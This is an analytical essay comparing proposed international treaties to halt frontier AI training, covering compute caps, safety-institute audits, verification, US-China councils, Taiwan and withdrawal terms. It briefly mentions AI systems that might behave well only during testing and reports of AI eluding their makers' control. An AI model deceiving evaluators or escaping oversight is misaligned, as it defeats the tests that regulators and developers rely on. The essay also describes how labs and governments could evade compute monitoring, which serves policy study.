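The first assumption is that regulators can be independent. The study's leading counterexample is the 2020 stock-market launch of Ant Group, a Chinese finance company. China's securities regulator blocked it at the last minute after the company's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities. In the study's AI equivalent, officials and companies pressure the regulator until it under-reports one training run and accepts a rigged test of another. But the Ant case mainly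 shows how quickly Beijing can stop a powerful company when it wants to. That power would help a treaty as long as the leadership supported it, though nobody would be left to enforce the treaty if the leadership changed its mind.

The author suggests fixing this by giving up on independence and aiming for competence and outside verification, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. But as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which facilities to offer for inspection. This weakens the precedent, because an AI treaty that let China do the same would not satisfy the United States.

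Local officials are a more convincing problem. Beijing rewards them for growth and investment, so they may protect a local company from rules that Beijing itself supports. During the campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Local officials could similarly protect an AI laboratory that had become a source of regional pride by delaying inspections and filtering the information that reaches the national regulator. The paper cites iFlytek in Anhui province and the cloud-computing centres in Guizhou as having strong local backing.

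The suggested fix is partly diplomatic. China would be unlikely to sign a text that calls its local officials untrustworthy, but the Commission could offer them equipment and training, and Commission staff could observe what was going on while providing it. The author also considers giving the Communist Party a more direct role in enforcement, citing research that links Party involvement to more openness in food-safety regulation. The author is unsure because this would give more control to the same leadership that might later decide to break the treaty.

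Companies could also evade the rules without any official's help. In one scenario, a laboratory trains several models, each under the compute threshold, partly on grey-market chips, then combines them into a far more capable system after passing its audit. The author expects little resistance from inside Chinese companies, citing the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors. Possible defences include saving copies of a model throughout its training, checking the training records against the computation a company declared, and building monitoring into chips. American companies could do the same, so a treaty would need these defences everywhere.

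The author considers the fourth problem, a change in national incentives, the most serious. While China depends on foreign chips, breaking a treaty could cut off its supply. Once it can make enough advanced chips at home, that threat loses most of its force, as it already has for the United States. States have left treaties when their interests changed, as the United States did when it abandoned the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build missile defences. Under an AI treaty, either country could be the first to openly support a laboratory that skirts the rules, and the other would follow.

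*A Narrow Path* deals with this danger in Phase 1, which the author thinks is too late. The study recommends offering rewards from the start, including access to advanced chips with built-in safeguards, senior roles in GUARD and a promise to share the profits of any safe general AI. The chips would probably interest China most, but this offer loses value as Chinese factories improve, so it is worth more if the United States makes it early.

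## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In November 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in an article in TIME. The treaty would let its members keep developing AI until it came close to escaping human control. Miotti and Wasil's treaty, by contrast, would have stopped large training runs as soon as it took effect, and *A Narrow Path* asks countries to pass its laws immediately. In March 2025 two members of the Observatory, Rebecca Scholefield and Otto Barten, published a longer paper with the independent researcher Samuel Martin. The paper reviews earlier proposals and recommends provisions for the treaty, but it doesn't include draft articles.

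The TIME article gives three reasons for doubting alignment: research on it was progressing more slowly than AI itself, philosophers had not settled which values a superintelligence should follow, and one well-behaved system would not necessarily stop someone else's dangerous one. The Observatory concluded that governments should prevent anyone from building AI that humans could lose control over. It thought many people would reject an immediate pause like the one PauseAI proposed, since human-level AI might still be a long way off and the technology could do a lot of good in the meantime. But it also thought that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might bring human-level AI within a few months of training, so governments needed to have an agreement ready beforehand.

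### The trigger and the need for both powers

"Conditional" refers to a capability trigger. Once AI came too close to loss of control, members would "halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders". Until then, their companies could continue training. The halt would not cover narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or finding medicines.

The Observatory wants both the United States and China in the treaty, but "conditional" does not mean that the United States would stop only if China did. The TIME article says that the signatories "should include at least the U.S. and China". Scholefield and colleagues write: "To be effective, states parties would need to include the US and China." They present this as a judgment about what would make the treaty work, not as a legal condition. They recommend no threshold for entry into force, and none of their provisions would keep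 the treaty from binding its first members while either power stayed out. Negotiators could require named states to join before the treaty takes effect, as they did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the paper does not recommend this.

Barten gave a reason for wanting broad membership in a discussion under Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*. He argued that in a world with many powerful AI systems, a successful alignment project protects people only if its aligned AI can stop someone else's unaligned one, and little research has tested whether it could. A treaty that prevented every unsafe project would remove the need for both alignment and a strong defence. This is a good argument for a treaty, but it holds only if the treaty prevents every unsafe project, since a single non-party with enough chips could undo the protection.

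The missing entry condition matters mainly after the trigger. If the United States ratified first, it would have to accept audits and reporting rules, but its companies could continue training. If the trigger then fired before China joined, the United States would have to stop without China. Drafters could make only the halt depend on both countries being members, as with Miotti and Wasil's ban, but then no country would have to stop if the danger arrived before China joined.

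### From company pledges to a treaty

The Observatory took the idea of a trigger from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), published in its final form in Science in May 2024. They asked the major AI companies to make "if-then" commitments, promising to take specific safety measures if they found specific dangerous capabilities in their systems. For example, a company might promise to withhold a model if tests showed that it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Outsiders would scrutinise these promises, which were a stopgap until governments finished writing regulations.

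Two of their other recommendations are closer to the treaty. They wanted governments to adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. They also wanted governments to be ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities. Neither makes one country's halt depend on another's. The Observatory turned the if-then commitment into a promise between states.

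Several of the paper's authors worked in China, including Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University. Scientists in both countries could evidently agree on a trigger in principle, but none of them could commit the Chinese government to it.

### What the earlier proposals agree on

According to Scholefield and colleagues, most proposals since 2023 use training compute as a first filter for risky models. Their thresholds vary widely, from Miotti and Wasil's 10²¹ FLOP to PauseAI's 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. A group led by Robert Trager chose 10²⁴. President Biden's 2023 executive order and a vetoed California bill both used a higher threshold than any of these, 10²⁶.

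Miotti and Wasil would have members review their proposed threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggest doing so as often as every couple of months. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others describe levels of risk rather than numerical thresholds. Their plan would stop development that poses an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist, which is close to the Observatory's trigger.

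The proposals also disagree on who may work above the limit. Bilge, Miotti and Wasil, and Cass-Beggs's group would all let a shared international laboratory continue some work above it. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption, which avoids a dispute over who would run the laboratory but loses the laboratory's appeal to countries without leading AI companies.

Most of the treaty proposals are open to many countries, but some supporters think a treaty between two states would be easier to reach in the short term. Trager's group proposes that an international organisation certify countries that follow its safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, so if both the United States and China adopted the scheme, others would have a strong commercial reason to follow. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick doubt that governments can negotiate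 a single treaty soon. They expect overlapping groups of states to begin with nonbinding agreements, which might lead to binding ones.

Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining, and cite research showing that treaties work better when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. Yet their list of provisions contains no trade rule and no penalty for states that stay out. They also do not compare the entry thresholds of the treaties they review.

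### From audit to halt

AI safety institutes would run most of the system that Scholefield and colleagues recommend. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The institutes set a compute threshold, revise it as methods improve, and may add other measures of risk. Ideally the rules cover military and government projects as well as private ones.
2. Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses. Governments track chips through customs and financial records, look for data centres by satellite and carry out inspections.
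3. Institutes or other public bodies test each model above the threshold during its development, at intervals the institutes approve. The testers get partial or full access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and its safety culture.
4. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse. They may ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a set limit.
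5. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the member states must ensure that the model's development pauses.

The last two steps are somewhat inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. The developer bears it if the institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but the institutes bear it if the duty to pause arises only when they determine that the risk is unacceptable. The paper doesn't explain what happens when an institute has no proof either way. This could be the usual result because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model may fail at a task in one test and succeed in a slightly different setting.

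Positive test results can also mislead. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti, who notes that a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a non-expert make a weapon. He recommends tests whose results would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a bioweapon. A treaty between rivals needs such tests because the results have to convince two governments that distrust each other. Tests for loss of control are harder to design, because an advanced system might behave well only during testing.

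The TIME article suggests a numerical limit. A company could continue developing general AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below about 0.002% a year, or one failure in 50,000 years, a figure the Observatory takes from nuclear reactors. To confirm this with 95% confidence from experience alone, regulators would need to observe about 150,000 years of operation without a failure, added up across comparable systems, so they would have to rely on theory and safety cases, and the science behind both is young. The limit is also less strict than it looks, because if a hundred systems each ran exactly that risk independently, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. A loss of control might also harm everyone, rather than the single region that a reactor accident would usually harm.

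The two versions of the proposal also differ on how much training would stop. In the TIME version, reaching the trigger halts all potentially unsafe training within the members' borders. In the 2025 paper, the institutes pause only the model they judge too risky. If an American laboratory reached the dangerous level seven months ahead of China (Finke's estimate of the lead), the paper's rule would pause the American model while Chinese laboratories kept working until their own model reached the same level. The United States would lose its lead, but it would not fall behind as long as China's testers applied the same standard. A general halt would preserve the lead, so American officials would probably prefer it, while Chinese officials would probably prefer the paper's version.

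Neither version contains a procedure for restarting. Presumably a developer could resume once it had improved its safeguards and convinced the institutes. But the Observatory has not specified whether foreign institutes would have to agree, or whether members would resume on the same day. Governments would need to settle this in advance, because the first country to restart would gain an advantage.

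### If one institute says stop and another does not

Scholefield and colleagues refer throughout to "AISIs" in the plural and give no rule for disagreements among them. Suppose that each of two institutes correctly identifies a dangerous model 80% of the time, and wrongly condemns an acceptable one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the decision rule makes a large difference:

| Rule for a halt | Dangerous models that slip through | Acceptable models halted |
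|---|---|---|
| Either institute can order it | 4% | 19% |
| Only the developer's own institute decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both institutes must agree | 36% | 1% |

Letting either institute order a halt gives the best protection, and it may be worth the false alarms if the danger is extinction. But the table is based on the assumption that both institutes are honest. A Chinese institute that could halt American models would have a reason to exaggerate their dangers, especially if China's models were not yet advanced enough for the same ruling to affect them. Requiring both institutes to agree would let either government protect its companies by having its institute object. As a compromise, either institute could order a short halt to frontier training in both countries while a joint panel examined the evidence. A false alarm would then hurt both countries, though it would probably still hurt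 the leader more.

Limited access to models makes disagreement between institutes more likely. Some tests require full access to a model and staff with security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect the institutes to recognise one another's results. The British and American institutes have jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their countries are close allies. The United States would find it much harder to accept a Chinese report on a Chinese model that American experts had not examined.

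Barten met a related objection when he posted the TIME article on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (Otto, 2024). A reader complained that the article promised a solution but left the crucial details to the institutes. Barten changed the title, which had come from TIME, and replied that the Observatory was only outlining a solution and that others would have to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause". That describes the proposal fairly, but governments could hardly ratify a duty to halt without knowing how anyone would decide when it began. The paper published four months later added the audits but still left that question to the institutes.

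### What became of the institutes

Governments established an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, the same month as the TIME article. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the UK government. China is not a member. Scholefield and colleagues noted in 2025 that China had no official national institute, although the TIME article had listed it among the countries with one. Five Chinese organisations together performed similar functions. Two of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also build AI models, so they lack the independence from developers that the Observatory saw as a strength of public institutes.

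In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul, the members completed their first guidance for outside testers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. A treaty would need this work, since institutes can hardly apply a common trigger if the same model scores differently in each country's tests. But the network does not have the treaty's central task of deciding when AI is too dangerous, and it has no power to impose a pause.

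The Canadian institute has argued for openness about the purpose and methods of tests, but would withhold sensitive details of tests on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but under a treaty it would require a rival government to accept a finding without seeing some of the most important evidence.

The American institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, lost much of its standing in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department deleted from its website a description of the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing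 its assessments of AI models, and Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to White House officials about reports of that order. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute its findings, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring it more influence and money.

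These changes weaken the Observatory's case for leaving the decision to the institutes. It argued that public institutes would be independent of the mostly private AI laboratories, but a treaty also needs testers who can report against the wishes of their own government. That matters most for military projects, where the government is the developer or the customer. If the White House can remove the center's director and stop its reports, Chinese officials have little reason to trust a finding that an American model is safe. American officials would doubt a Chinese state body for the same reason. A joint inspectorate with staff from both countries might be more credible. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they would still leave each state to enforce a pause itself.

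### Whether a later halt is easier to accept

A capability trigger makes it easier for governments that disagree about the danger to sign the treaty. If a government thinks the trigger will fire with probability *q*, and that it would lose *C* from a halt, its expected loss is *q* × *C*. A sceptical government puts *q* near zero and so expects to lose little by signing, while a worried government puts *q* much higher but wants the halt to happen. Bengio and colleagues similarly recommended automatic triggers for national policy to prepare for sudden breakthroughs despite disagreement about how fast AI will advance. Waiting for the trigger also leaves existing products on the market and gives alignment researchers more capable models to study.

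A sceptical government's signature is less valuable than it looks, though, because a government that never expected to stop may change its mind when the trigger fires. The treaty postpones the hardest part of the bargain until that point, when each side's companies would have invested more and the systems they had to give up would be the most useful yet. The government could then withdraw, or press its institute to find the risk acceptable.

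The institutes might also notice the danger too late. If a dangerous ability doubles every *T* months, testers examine models every *k* months and governments take *d* months to act on a result, the ability could grow by a factor of 2^((*k* + *d*)/*T*) before the halt. With a doubling time of six months, quarterly tests and three months to act, it could double. The institutes would then have to set the trigger at half the dangerous level or lower, with a further margin for anything their tests missed. A sudden breakthrough of the kind the TIME article describes could exceed even a generous margin. A trigger set low enough to be safe might fire almost immediately, making the treaty little different from an unconditional pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 drafts reject waiting for such a trigger.

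In 2024 the Observatory wrote that all existing AI was "far below loss of control level". Two years later, the ABC News article described alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. Under the treaty, the institutes would have had to decide whether those incidents meant AI was now too close to the limit. With no treaty in force, President Trump asked the leading companies in September 2026 to undertake "tremendous self-policing" and did not say how his administration would monitor it. A trigger works only if the treaty is in force before AI reaches the limit, so postponing the halt does not give governments more time to negotiate.

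The Observatory had hoped that Trump's return would help. The TIME article cited concern about AI among people close to him and suggested that his government might be able to bring China into a treaty. A reader of Barten's forum post objected that the Trumps were interested in advanced AI because they wanted to beat China to it, which is nearly the opposite of wanting a joint halt. Barten replied that awareness of how powerful AI could become is often a first step towards concern about its risks, though he granted that it could also increase the risk in other ways. The reader was not persuaded and cited prominent Republicans who were openly hostile to AI safety.

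After the 2025 paper came out, another reader commented on a post by the Existential Risk Observatory, comparing the problem to climate talks, in which large economies have resisted giving up their advantages. The reader suggested that regional groups such as the European Union, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could put pressure on the leading powers. Barten called this an "interesting approach" but did not discuss it further. Such groups could make access to their markets depend on safety rules, much as Trager's group proposed. They would have the most influence over companies that want to sell abroad, and much less over a military project that either government kept secret.

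## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's two 2025 drafts and who must join them

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced two draft treaties that would halt large training runs as soon as they took effect, without waiting for AI to reach a set level of capability. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025) dates from September and is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a November revision by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Both drafts have fifteen articles and share much of their wording, but they give control of the halt to very different groups of states.

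### What both drafts would stop

Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap that Miotti and Wasil chose in 2023. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² FLOP to an international body, which could monitor and pause them. Smaller runs would need no approval. Both drafts close the 32-bit loophole in the 2023 treaty by counting operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total.

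Members could keep using the AI they already had. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap and released many of them for public download, so the drafters saw no feasible way to stop people from running them. The drafts instead ban further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ FLOP. A state would therefore give up much less by joining than it would under the 2023 treaty.

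Members would also have to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster at the limit would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented an earlier version that set the limit at eight H100s.

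One reader of the November draft thought a limit of sixteen chips was still too low and suggested about 64. A sixteen-chip cluster running at half its full speed would need almost 2,000 years to complete one of the largest training runs of the time, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One of the drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from the draft's cap on training runs. To prevent runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which need 500 times less computation than the largest runs, inspectors have to watch much smaller clusters.

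Both drafts also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that once needed 2.4 × 10²⁶. An international body would decide which research to ban. When a reader asked how, a drafter admitted that the team had no good answers yet. A government would therefore join without knowing how much of its computer science research the ban would cover.

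### A council of fifteen and a council of two

The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all members, a fifteen-seat council and a technical secretariat. The November draft replaces the agency with a smaller technical body under a council that at first includes only the United States and China.

| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with others possible later |
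| Most council decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Agency review; 30 days without a reply or extension means approval | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Amendments to the articles | Any member can block | The council decides by consensus |

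Under the September rules, the United States and China would each have one vote on the council. Ten members make a quorum, and a majority of those voting can approve the secretariat's proposed changes to the compute cap. Six states could therefore raise or lower the cap even if both powers objected. Neither seems likely to accept this, though it would give smaller states real influence.

The drafters justify reserving seats for the Security Council's five permanent members by noting that the same five were the original nuclear powers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the treaty would probably have failed from the start without those five as central partners. But France and China did not join it until 1992, 22 years after it took effect. The reserved seats also fit the AI industry poorly. Britain, France and Russia would get permanent places, while the Netherlands, home of ASML,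 would have to win an election every two years.

The September annotations had already mentioned a treaty between the United States and China alone as an alternative. One drafter later said the team had moved away from a highly centralised authority. The new body would help states coordinate and leave most of the checking to the leading members' own intelligence agencies. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* describes the text as a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later, with a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two powers.

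This is a much better offer for the United States and China, since neither can be outvoted, but a country such as France would find it hard to accept. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need written permission from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both present at its data centre. The United States and China could also amend the agreement without French consent. France could recommend changes, but the council would not have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI development may get council seats, and leave this to negotiation.

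Consensus also weakens inspections where the two powers most need them. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, the council could order a short-notice inspection only if China agreed, and China would also have to approve the inspectors. These inspections are modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Under the September draft, eight of the fifteen council members could have ordered an inspection over China's objection.

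The November draft partly makes up for this by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China all its information, unfiltered. Each country would also run its own verification programme, using satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence. These methods would probably find a very large data centre, but an inspector would be better able to determine what a suspicious building contains.

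Lasting changes to the compute cap also require consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the cap at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both powers approved it. If training methods kept improving despite the research ban, either government could block the cuts to the cap needed to offset those improvements.

### Deadlines without a starting date

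Scher and colleagues write that the "viability of any agreement would require that both countries are party", but their draft has no rule that keeps it from binding one power before the other joins. It has no article on entry into force, so nothing in the text determines that date, although several deadlines depend on it. Members have 120 days from entry into force to gather their chip clusters in declared facilities and submit a register of them, and the first review conference takes place after three years.

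An AI system created before the agreement enters into force could stay in use even if its training exceeded the cap, but a developer could not start the same training run afterwards. This gives developers more reason to rush training before the cap applies, and governments might delay ratification to give their companies time.

The September draft has the same gap. It uses the same periods of 120 days and three years and also ends with an article on duration and withdrawal. The version Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published in conference proceedings in July does not fill the gap, because it contains only the main paper and refers readers to the earlier version for the articles. MIRI's summary describes all fifteen articles, and none covers entry into force.

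The drafters present both texts as examples for negotiators to revise, and wrote in September that they were "not well-versed in international law". An entry clause would be easy to add, but the choice of clause would decide whether the United States could be bound before China.

If negotiators left the gap in place, the Vienna Convention's default would apply, and the treaty would enter into force only once every negotiating state had consented. This would work well for the November draft if only the United States and China negotiated it, because neither would be bound until both had agreed, as under a named-state condition. The September draft invites all states to sign, so the same default could give dozens of governments a veto.

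The November draft would also hardly function without both the United States and China. If only the United States and Britain brought it into force, the council would lack one of its two members, and no company could start a monitored run because there would be no Chinese inspector to approve it. But the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP would still apply to American companies. Adding one sentence could prevent this, by stating that the agreement enters into force on the day both the United States and China have ratified it.

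The draft also lacks a rule for states that join later. It counts the 120 days from the agreement's entry into force, so a country that joined in the second year would already have missed the deadline. The text doesn't explain how a country joins, either. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can accede only if the treaty allows it or the existing parties agree, so in practice either founding power could keep another country out.

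Article V's 120-day deadline for chips is probably too short even for the founders. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years to find the remaining clusters, down to 16 H100-equivalents. A large country that followed this schedule would miss the deadline. The early days matter most for trust between rivals, because the largest clusters could complete a banned training run fastest. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

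### Six stages from declaration to superintelligence

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the agreement in one step. Appendix C of their paper describes a path with six stages, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation":

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They rule out certain uses and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks, hospitals and election systems. Both countries begin tracking chips and research, exchange limited information and start work on verification methods. Other interested governments join early talks and help fund safety research.
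2. The two countries set up secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Once a year, each confidentially tells the other what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they use and where its data centres are, but keeps the models and algorithms secret. Each also announces very large training runs in advance. Other states voluntarily disclose how many large data centres and models they have, and may pool resources so that they need not all run their own AI programmes.
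3. The two countries lead negotiations on the training ban, the chip rules and the research restrictions, and test ways of checking how chips are used. Other countries make safety commitments and invest in shared research facilities.
4. Governments put the full agreement into effect, and the halt begins.
5. Member states use the time to work on alignment, and on preventing mass unemployment, misuse of AI and extreme concentrations of power. They also protect critical infrastructure together and adapt the agreement as circumstances change.
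6. The world builds superintelligence safely, using what it learned in the fifth stage, and keeps its safety institutions in place.

On this path, neither power has to cap its training until the fourth stage, when both stop together. The early stages have some value even if the later ones never happen. The two countries can promise not to attack hospitals whatever they believe about extinction, and the disclosures would give each a first estimate of the other's chips.

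The disadvantage is that Appendix C sets no dates or tests for moving from one stage to the next, so the two governments could exchange information for years while their companies trained larger systems. The annotations to the September draft had advised against such smaller first steps, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. In the November draft, MIRI seems just as worried, but it saw no political will for the full agreement and some chance of support for lesser measures.

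A slow approach could also make cheating easier. Scher pointed out in his talk that a government expecting inspectors to come for its chips in a year might build a secret data centre first. Openly negotiating a chip register would give governments that warning. Scher and his co-authors therefore want intelligence agencies to start locating large clusters before the agreement takes effect.

### Taiwan

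Taiwan's chip factories are a problem for any version of the agreement, because Taiwan is outside the UN and China claims it as its territory. Scher tentatively estimated that about three factories worldwide make all the processor dies for AI chips. Inspectors could track nearly all new supply at those sites, but only if the authorities there let them in.

Both drafts suggest following a nuclear precedent for Taiwan. Taiwan has said it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it allows the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan would likewise declare that it accepts the AI agreement's principles and would open its factories to routine and short-notice inspections. China would not have to recognise Taiwan as a state, and Taiwan's declaration would provide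 the consent that international law requires.

The precedent is less exact than the drafters suggest. The government in Taipei signed the nuclear treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, before it lost China's seat at the UN, though the drafters describe Taiwan as following the treaty without having signed it. Taiwan later kept a commitment it had made while most countries still treated it as a normal treaty partner. Under an AI agreement, it would be asked to accept new obligations without a seat, a vote or formal membership.

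The November council makes this harder. Taiwan would have to open its most important industry to a body whose decisions Beijing could veto, and pass detailed information about its factories to a government that threatens to take the island by force. The September agency would have spread control among fifteen states, although China would have had a reserved seat and Taiwan none. Taipei might more easily accept factory visits by American or other neutral inspectors, but China would then have to trust their reports.

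Both drafts also need an exception for Taiwan. Article I allows only members to own or operate the chipmaking capacity that the agreement covers. Taiwan would not be a member, so Article I, read literally, would require its factories to close, although the proposed inspections are meant to keep them under supervision.

### Why the authors would not wait

The Existential Risk Observatory's treaty would wait for a capability trigger, but Scher and colleagues reject this approach because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Scher compared it to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, and so should brake now.

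The analogy is a reason not to wait, but it doesn't help decide how early to stop. Someone could have used it in 2019 to justify banning systems far weaker than today's chatbots. The proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is based on a separate judgment that models trained at about that scale with 2025 methods were not dangerous. The cap is slightly below the scale of the leading models of the time, to leave room for better algorithms.

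Their second argument is that a treaty would have to control more once someone has trained a dangerous system. Until then, it can restrict new training and leave people free to run existing models. Afterwards, governments must also control who runs the dangerous system and for what purpose. Inspectors would then need to know far more about what each data centre was doing, and governments would probably resist that more strongly than a limit on training.

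The same applies to AI that can do AI research. The case that a research ban was enforceable rested partly on the fact that only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, and whistleblowers could report secret projects. Scher warned that if AI systems did most of the research, inspectors would instead have to find out whether anyone was using a model to do it. This problem has grown as laboratories have come to rely more on AI. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, published in August 2026, examines the related problem of how the growing use of computation to run models affects their regulation.

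Delay also puts more chips in the hands of more owners each year, and governments that come to see AI as decisive have more reason to build secret facilities. The authors believed that large secret state data centres probably did not exist in 2025. If they were right, an early agreement could have started from a fairly complete list of the world's largest clusters, while a later one would need to search for hidden ones.

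These are good reasons for a conservative limit, and the points about inspection hold even for someone who doubts that extinction is likely. They are less convincing for governments that are not yet worried. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies this. A government that puts the chance far lower would see mostly the losses, and might prefer a treaty that delayed them.

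### Objections to joining and leaving

Readers who discussed the November draft online doubted that either power would join. One asked what superpower would give a body authority that it could never take back. The same reader thought American politicians could accuse China of trying to slow them down if China proposed the agreement. Even if both presidents were worried, they would have to persuade the politicians and business leaders who supported them, and countries that saw no danger might regard the plan as a power grab.

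One of the drafters replied that the agreement assumes a world in which at least some leaders are already very concerned. Members of such a coalition would try to keep AI hardware away from outsiders, so a country would have to choose between supervised access to chips and very little access. This gives a middle-sized country a stronger reason to join than it gives the United States or China, since the coalition the drafter described depends on both of them having joined. Those two need another reason, and the only one in the plan is that each fears superintelligence and, by agreeing to halt, gets the other to halt too.

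The terms for leaving drew criticism too. The grounds for withdrawal match those in the 2023 treaty, but a member must give twelve months' notice instead of six. During that year it must destroy all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad to a place the council approves. A country that obeyed these terms would have no means of training advanced AI when it left, so it would gain almost nothing by withdrawing lawfully and, if determined to resume, would more likely ignore them. The drafter who responded to the criticism claimed no expertise in withdrawal terms and expected governments to negotiate them heavily.

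Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make leaving harder in practice. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could need regular licences from several countries to keep working, or both powers could keep their main data centres in third countries that could seize them. Unlike a notice period, these measures would work without the departing state's cooperation. But each country would have to trust its rival not to use a switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

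The switches may also be a weak threat, because a country that disabled its rival's chips could lose its own in return, unless it acted before the rival had time to respond. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a similar problem with Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and which would also start with a deal between the United States and China. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says people mainly take from the plan that the two countries should slow AI down, monitor the world's main sources of computing power and threaten to destroy each other's if the deal fails. Forethought argues that if the United States broke the deal, China would hesitate to attack American data centres because it would then lose its own.

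Supporters of Plan A also object that the institute has no plan for ending its halt. Their own plan, which Larsen describes as a recommendation, not a prediction, lets AI keep advancing under supervision and reach superintelligence by about 2040. One supporter argued online that the institute's agreement could last thirty years, during which governments might change or withdraw, and that similar arrangements had often collapsed in the group's wargames. The supporter also raised the older objection that a halt slows alignment research.

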